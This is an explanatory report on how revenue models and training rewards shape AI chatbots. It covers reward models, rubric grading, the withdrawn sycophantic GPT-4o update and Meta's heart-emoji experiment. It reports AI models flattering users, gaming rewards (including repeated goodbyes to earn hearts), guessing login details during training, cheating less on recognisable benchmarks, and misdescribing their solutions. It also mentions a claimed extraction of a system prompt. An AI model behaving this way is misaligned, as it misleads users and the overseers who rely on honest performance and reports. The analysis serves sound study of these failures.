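In a competitive market, a bad product can also reduce a company's revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months before and 20% below the company's internal expectations. Forlini reports that the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model was partly to blame. Several early testers had said publicly that they disliked it, and one recommended a model from Anthropic for coding instead. Programmers can often tell when a model does a job badly, but someone whose chatbot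 praises a poor business plan may not find out for months. Competition therefore gives a company less reason to fix flaws that customers don't notice.

One way to test whether companies fear moving first is to see if they accept limits more readily when their rivals must accept them too. "What makes a company change its objective?" discusses this further, using legal settlements.

### Does it matter what the customer pays for?

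OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, for adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. By 31 August the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though the last figure may reflect a seasonal peak. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts that at about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, and ChatGPT also has more than 100 million paying users. Advertising revenue is growing fast, but it can't account for most of OpenAI's interest in how much people use ChatGPT.

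Before the launch, OpenAI promised that it would not let adverts influence answers. It added in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In August 2025 it had similarly written that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but the same post said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These statements are compatible, because OpenAI can reject time spent as a goal and still use retention as a measure of success. According to Friar's account of the business, habitual use makes income more predictable, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to measure retention.

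OpenAI's advert pricing weakens the link between revenue and time spent. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and by August most campaigns either paid per click or had the system aim for outcomes such as sales. A short conversation about which accounting software to buy may therefore earn more than an evening of small talk. OpenAI would still gain from having more of these profitable conversations, and from answers that nudged people towards a purchase. To prevent such nudging, it runs the advertising system on models and code separate from those that write the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

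Anthropic argued in *Claude is a space to think* that even adverts shown apart from the answers create an incentive to get people to spend more time and return more often, and it promised to keep its Claude models free of adverts. Separate code doesn't stop the managers who set training goals from knowing what brings in money. Anthropic also said that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has them. In September 2026, OpenAI started testing sponsored agents, which people can chat with after clicking an advert (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). This shows that the formats have expanded, but it doesn't prove that the answers have changed. OpenAI had written in March 2026, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics".

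Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising a rival's business, and it left itself room to revisit its decision. Its results do show that an AI company can grow without adverts. Its October 2026 share filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and no advertising model, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Huxiu reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. But Anthropic sells largely to businesses, so its success doesn't show that a free chatbot for a billion people could do without adverts.

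Subscriptions create a different incentive. A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same for ten conversations as for a thousand, and every extra conversation uses computing power, which Friar calls the scarcest resource in AI. The company has no direct reason to lengthen conversations, but it has a strong one to prevent cancellations. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 1/0.05 = 20 months and, at $20 a month, brings in $400. If 4% cancel, it lasts 25 months and brings in $500. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may renew as reliably as someone it helps, so subscription income doesn't show which kind of subscriber a company has.

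Business customers can more easily check what they get. Many pay by usage, which gives the seller a reason to want more text processed, even when the work doesn't need it. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' growing resistance to such bills. Customers who compare the bill with the work done can switch to a cheaper model. Friar expects some future contracts to charge for outcomes instead of usage.

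| What the customer pays for | What raises income | Link to engagement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts, by the view | More visits and more adverts per visit | Strong | Compulsive use pays |
| Adverts, by the click or sale | More conversations close to a purchase | Weaker for time, strong for visits | Steering people towards purchases pays |
| A flat subscription | Fewer cancellations | Weak for time, strong for retention | Dependent users renew too |
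| Business use, by quantity | More text processed | Weak for attention, strong for volume | Needless work pays |
| Completed work | More jobs that pass the customer's check | Weak | Work that only looks complete may pass |

Payment for completed work does the most to weaken the link between revenue and engagement, but it brings back the problem of measurement, because somebody has to define a finished job and check it. A company can do that fairly easily for a program that must pass a set of tests, but can hardly do it at all for advice about a marriage.

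### What does measurement cost leave unexplained?

Facebook's reversal in India suggests that companies may not adopt a better objective even when they can measure it. When MSI reduced daily users there, the company brought back recommended video despite Zuckerberg's worries about passive viewing. Revenue, or the growth expected to produce it, explains such a reversal better than the difficulty of measurement does.

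Dependence on revenue does not explain well the delays that protected no income. Facebook, for example, lost no activity when it dropped the points for angry reactions. Revenue also does not determine which proxy a company will use. YouTube has ranked videos by clicks, then by watch time, then partly by survey answers, and has depended on advertising throughout. The need for income limits how much user activity a company will give up, but within that limit the choice of proxy depends more on what staff can measure and what reviewers will accept.

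The limit is tighter when managers don't look far ahead. In the model of niche items by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, the policy that served users better reduced engagement by 0.12% on a patient platform and by 10.6% on an impatient one. If income falls in proportion to engagement, the platform with $10 billion in advertising income would lose $12 million a year if it were patient and $1.06 billion if it were impatient. Many companies could afford $12 million if they could show a large gain for users, so the patient company's main obstacle is measuring that gain. The impatient company would have a reason to reject the policy even if it could measure the gain perfectly.

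## What do AI labs reward in training, and why those signals?

Regardless of commercial pressure, an AI lab has to score every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly scored answers more likely. If a lab goes through 12,500 prompts five times and the model writes eight answers to each prompt every time, the lab has 500,000 answers to score. At two minutes each, scoring them by hand would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

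Labs therefore score answers automatically, or collect people's judgements on a smaller sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. These are the main signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Cost and speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' comparisons | Which of two answers a rater prefers | Expensive and slow | Errors the rater can't spot |
| Users' ratings and choices | Whether a user liked an answer at the time | Almost free and constant | Whether the advice worked; people who never rate |
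| AI graders with written principles or rubrics | Whether an answer meets the criteria | Quick, but accurate graders cost more | Faults that nobody listed |
| Verifiable rewards | Whether an answer passes an automatic check | Very cheap once somebody has written the check | Whatever the check doesn't cover |

### How a reward model works

A reward model turns people's choices into one number per answer. In the standard version, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

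Chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a large lead gives a chance close to 100%.

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to request. Answer A corrects the mistake and answer B goes along with it. If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that 69% of raters will choose A. Engineers then fit the scores to real choices:

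1. Each time a rater chooses A, the gap between the scores widens by a small step proportional to 0.31, the chance the model had given to B.
2. Each time a rater chooses B, the gap narrows by a step proportional to 0.69.
3. If 69 raters in 100 choose A, the steps cancel out, because 69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69. If 80 choose A, the gap grows until it reaches 1.39, where the model predicts 80%.

After many comparisons on many prompts, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. The lab then trains the chat model to maximise

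average score − c × drift

where drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and c is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model that learned from ordinary answers may misjudge strange ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this trade-off. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The new chance of each answer is its old chance multiplied by e^(score/c), rescaled so that the chances add up to 1.

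### How a slight taste for agreement grows

Suppose that when a user holds a false belief, raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model will learn a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favour of agreeing. Suppose also that the starting model agrees with false beliefs in 20% of its answers. The formula gives these results:

| Penalty weight (c) | Answers that agree after training |
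|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Raters still prefer agreeing answers by only 55 to 45. But every agreeing answer now gets a higher score, and only the penalty limits how much the model favors them.

Hiring more raters doesn't solve this, because it only cancels out their independent mistakes. The reward model estimates any bias they share more precisely. Labs often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which this check would not remove.

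Occasional strong disapproval may not help much either. For example, there might be one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing ones, nine of which beat the correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dangerous and beats the correction only 1% of the time. On average, the agreeing answers score slightly lower than the correction, so very gentle training reduces agreement. But when training is stronger, with c below about 10, it mostly removes the dangerous answer, favours the other nine, and increases agreement overall.

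Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the 55% example, the lab would subtract 0.2 from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The lab would need to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Do raters really prefer agreement?

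In the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the chance that a rater preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

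Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

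Newer work suggests the bias depends on who rates the answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable.

| Source of choices | All claims | False claims about morals or relationships |
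|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers, acting as the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Real users of Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Many of the positive gaps are harmless because they arise where the user is right and a good answer would agree. The largest figure in the table, 23.4 points, is for people judging replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that these people would reward agreement most, since they may share the misconception in the prompt. The last column fits that conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their prompts and instructions, and the crowd workers have the largest gap across all claims.

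Most sycophancy may arise before a model is trained on raters' preferences. Before that stage, a model learns to predict ordinary text and then to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage, using three tests. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

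*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether 13 versions of open models dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Models that had only learned to predict text largely did not, while every version with further training did. Yang and colleagues found high rates of a similar behaviour even in text-prediction models, so the two studies disagree about where the behaviour begins. Neither result shows that raters are the main cause, because the further training also includes imitation.

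Raters' choices are still a problem for labs even if they create little sycophancy, because they may not remove it. Sharma and colleagues noted that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. But raters' choices can also reduce sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, the agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, and choosing the highest-scoring answers made the model less sycophantic, a benefit labs would lose if they stopped using those choices.

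### How far can a lab push a reward model?

Even a reward model that doesn't favour agreement becomes misleading if a lab optimises its score too hard. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores.

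The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the drift, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best of 16 answers has a gold score of 0.99. The gold score peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and his colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

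Results improved with more comparisons and larger reward models, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty worked like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. The experiment measured loss of agreement with another model, not with people, so a lab can't use it to decide exactly where to stop.

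Labs still use reward models despite this flaw because they can avoid the worst of it by stopping optimisation before the peak. But to find the peak, a lab needs a better measure than the reward model, and it will usually have chosen the reward model because the better measure was too expensive to use throughout.

### When another model does the grading

An AI grader can replace people or supplement them. Some labs have divided the work by subject. For Claude 2, Anthropic used human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, according to Sharma and colleagues. A newer method gives the grader a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

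Reward = (weight of wanted points present + weight of unwanted points absent) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for a correct dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending aspirin. A short answer that gives the correct dose and avoids aspirin but doesn't explain when to see a doctor gets 7 of 10 points, a score of 0.7. A second answer meets all three criteria but adds a page of padding and a false claim about vaccines. It scores 1 because the rubric has no criteria for padding or claims about vaccines.

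Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the grader's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, once with a cheap grader and once with a more accurate one. A panel of three stronger models checked the results. The cheap grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the more accurate one agreed on 92% of each.

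With the cheap grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the medical criteria that this grader newly marked as met, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. The grader typically erred by giving credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim that the answer only implied. With the better grader, the panel rejected 15–21%, and the share did not grow. The better grader costs much more to run, which Mahmoud and colleagues cite as one reason weak graders remain common.

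Paying for the better grader did not fix the rubric. The panel compared the trained model's medical answers with those from before training. It preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

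A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. People can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The panel consisted of AI models, which may miss the same problems as the graders, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another.

Other experiments have found related problems:

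- In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric when the required explanation was missing. At one late point in training, all eight answers had full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer rank them.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader so that they could watch a model begin to exploit them.
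- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric scores produce the same rise and fall as Gao's reward models when researchers test on unfamiliar kinds of question. Its remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria each time, so that the model can't rely on any one of them.

Written principles can also reintroduce a bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour flattery. They trained one small model with rubrics that emphasised these values and another with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so written principles don't always increase inappropriate agreement. The section "Which measurements can stand in for a better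 target?" covers whether AI graders could replace people's approval.

### How models game automatic checks

A verifiable reward is based on an objective check rather than taste, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right. A computer can run the check as often as training requires. Verifiable rewards have worked very well for mathematics and coding.

A model can still pass the check without doing the task. Suppose a lab asks for a program that recognises prime numbers, and tests it on 7, 9 and 13. A program that just stores the answers "yes, no, yes" gets full marks. Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures to the specification, since nobody's preferences are involved. The lab can add more tests, but a large training run uses many tasks, and the tests for each may have gaps.

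Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some training tasks in which the model operates a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in tasks held out of training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from future runs. A lab can usually fix this kind of reward one task at a time, so it has little reason to abandon the method. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model.

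Tests of the newer Fable 5.2 also point to less cheating, though the reason is uncertain. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. It did so about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task, it cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. With the same sentence added, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions and exploited a weak grader on another task. peralice calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, low cheating rates in tests that models can recognise may overstate how much cheating has declined elsewhere.

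Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily reduce flattery. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a final training stage with verifiable rewards. One of them, OLMo 3, agreed with users' stated opinions 82% of the time before that stage and 94% after it. Its other scores and all of the second model's scores changed by about four points or less.

### What do labs disclose?

Outsiders can read the weights in X's ranking formula, but the leading AI labs publish nothing comparable about their rewards. According to Anthropic's card, paid workers help improve its models by choosing between answers, and later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The card's description of training doesn't list the reward signals or their weights. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods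 for the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

OpenAI gave more detail in 2025, when it explained why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update. Besides the signals already described, it said it considers compliance with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It also mentioned a "primary reward signal" but didn't say what it was or how much weight it had.

As a result, most evidence about particular stages of training comes from small open models. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy because the developers of those models had released versions from each stage and most of the training data. Leading labs may have better raters, graders and tests, or unpublished fixes. Outsiders can see that a released model still has a flaw, but they usually can't tell which reward sustains it.

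### Why labs keep using approval

People's approval has practical advantages that the more precise signals lack. It covers open-ended tasks such as writing a wedding speech, because a person can read two attempts and choose one. A rubric could also cover such tasks, but somebody has to write it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the rubrics for 500 prompts, which contained 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per prompt.

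Approval data also has the same format for every topic. A choice between two poems and a choice between two tax explanations are both recorded as a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the same reward model can learn from both. A lab that already has the code to fit and optimise a reward model can add a subject by collecting more choices. A new automatic check, by contrast, may need its own software, and people have to keep testing whether it can be cheated.

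Labs can also argue that no single signal has to be right, because different signals catch different errors. A unit test may catch a bug that raters miss, but it can't detect a rude explanation that they would reject. OpenAI says that better and more comprehensive signals produce better models, though "each one has its quirks". It also says that its primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check before the GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

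This argument works best when the signals fail in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their cheap and expensive graders made almost the same mix of mistakes, although the cheap one made about seven times as many. Adding a second grader with a similar mix of mistakes would protect less than adding a test of something else.

The balance between signals also depends on their weights. OpenAI calls defining the correct set of signals "a difficult question", and one reason is that a small change in weight can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.3 lower than a correction, while users' ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and users' ratings a weight of 0.5, agreement scores 0.05 lower overall. If the weight of the ratings rises to 0.7, agreement scores 0.05 higher. If a model starts by agreeing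 20% of the time, training with a penalty weight of 0.05 reduces agreement to 8% when the ratings have a weight of 0.5 and raises it to 40% when they have a weight of 0.7.

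## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval?

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The same update, which OpenAI soon had to withdraw, also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher data. In May, OpenAI explained that it often tests small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, an effect that testing one change at a time can easily miss.

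### How OpenAI chose the update

Engineers made many candidate versions and picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests of those. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH's A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, which the company's A/B tests also count, and a model trained that way will tend to do well in the test whether or not its answers are better.

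Daily returns were a more independent check, but OpenAI had reason to doubt them too. Five weeks before the release, it had published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) with the MIT Media Lab. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, including loneliness and emotional dependence. This was only a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. The study also analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group, so its effects might not show up in averages across all users. An increase in average daily returns could therefore have come partly from people who were becoming dependent.

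HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validate the user in extravagant language.

Accounts differ on how specific the objection was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be right if that discussion never reached the formal test results. If it took place before the release, as the employees' account implies, some staff had specifically identified sycophancy, which would make HH a clearer case of a known flaw than OpenAI's account suggests.

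OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, rather than ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so the difficulty of measuring sycophancy doesn't explain why OpenAI lacked one.

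### The rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that it told them they were geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

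The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

GG is better evidence of persistence than HH, which lasted only a few days. Altman had publicly acknowledged the flaw, and the company still restored GG for hundreds of millions of people. Restoring an even older model was the quickest way to remove more of the flattery, but it would also have removed improvements that users wanted.

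It is unclear how much of HH's behaviour came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's system prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If the text was genuine, some of the flattery came from an instruction that OpenAI could delete immediately. OpenAI said that changing the prompt reduced much of the harm, but did not say which words it had changed.

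### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' approval before it added the thumbs ratings. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported for The Wall Street Journal that a shift towards user feedback had helped to make the model sycophantic. The fuller text, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes the method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers and asked which was better. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal, and staff called the approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

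People who worked on GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily on these signals had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. When OpenAI put one such version on LM Arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. But LM Arena's method closely resembles LUPO's, so this result mainly confirmed that the training had worked as intended. One person who worked on GPT-4o said a company could train a model to share users' preferences in such comparisons and then "max out the score".

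LUPO also seems to have increased usage. One person who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as "a 'wow' bump". OpenAI displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards and praised it in staff meetings. Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those signals in later updates. The Journal's sources were anonymous and gave no figures for the rise or the weight given to the signals.

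These warnings make the April update look less like an isolated accident. For months, OpenAI had seen training on user approval raise the metrics it watched most closely, but it had no comparable measure of the harm. The thumbs ratings were another approval signal, and signals of that kind had already improved those metrics.

OpenAI reduced the influence of user feedback after the rollback but didn't abandon it. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. GPT-5 had a router that chose which model answered each message, and OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals that included people's preferences between responses. When Altman wrote his code red memo in December, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could use more of it.

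After users complained about GPT-5's colder tone, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI decided to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. These users may have been right that it suited them, but OpenAI would have seen the same loyalty if some of them had become dependent on it.

### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

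Meta has published a much more detailed experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. They chose hearts because the meaning was clear and because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week. The experiment had four steps:

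1. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would add a heart. Only about 0.1% of real replies get one, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data.
2. They compared its predictions with the results of A/B tests on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The correlation with the actual change in hearts was 0.95.
3. They trained three versions of a large Llama model, Meta's own family of models. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
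4. They tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The gain in hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187 extra per million replies.

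The word "bye" became more common because people often add a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. With the higher weight, the model sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish.

Saying goodbye was the most visible way of gaming the reward, but it probably explains little of the gain in hearts. The version with the higher weight produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye" per million. If each was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would add about 21 of the 280 extra hearts, or 7%. The rest presumably came from broader changes, such as a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Filtering out the goodbyes would therefore leave most of the effect on hearts, and possibly most of the loss of helpfulness.

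Someone who thanks a chatbot may enjoy a warm reply, so a cheerful tone isn't necessarily a fault. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on the choices of paid annotators. Its 16% fall shows that the two proxies conflicted once hearts had enough weight. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' preferences can differ from users', so the fall doesn't prove that users got worse help.

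The link between hearts and retention is also too weak to be much of a reason to train for hearts. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The strongest version raised that share by only 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a change of that size would raise the odds by about 0.02%. Hearts could be a sign that a user is satisfied even if increasing them isn't useful.

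Han and colleagues preferred the version with the lower weight, which they said struck a healthy balance. They also proposed using the heart predictor to screen new models before release, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warned that the predictor alone would mainly reward a positive tone. Using the same predictor for both training and release tests would recreate OpenAI's problem with thumbs ratings, because the tests would miss the same flaws as the training signal.

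### Do people trust a chatbot that takes their side?

Neither company's tests compared users' approval with the quality of the advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts and found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these experiments in detail.

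In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is in the wrong. The forum had blamed the person in each story, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an answer that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

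These are the results for the supportive chatbot in the live conversations, compared with the critical one:

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |

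A company that ran this as an A/B test would see only the first four rows, or related behaviour, and would release the supportive version. The last two rows concern the user's relationship with someone else, and no chatbot company routinely collects ratings from that person.

Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. They rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reason may be that models rarely tell users outright that they are right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The Decoder reports that the effect persisted when the answer had a neutral, machine-like tone and when the researchers told people that it came from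 an AI.

The critical chatbot in the live study was instructed to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People might like a balanced adviser as much as a flattering one, but the study didn't compare the two. The conflicts were also real but ambiguous, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment shows that taking someone's side wins approval and changes what they intend to do, but it doesn't show that a lab would necessarily lose users by making its model more even-handed.

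### What users approve of and what they regret

Anthropic has looked for the same pattern in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Examples include confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing romantic messages that the user sends word for word. Anthropic reported severe cases in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

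The researchers then classified more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings changed when there were signs in the conversation that the harm had already happened:

| Sign of harm in the conversation | Thumbs-up share compared with average |
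|---|---|
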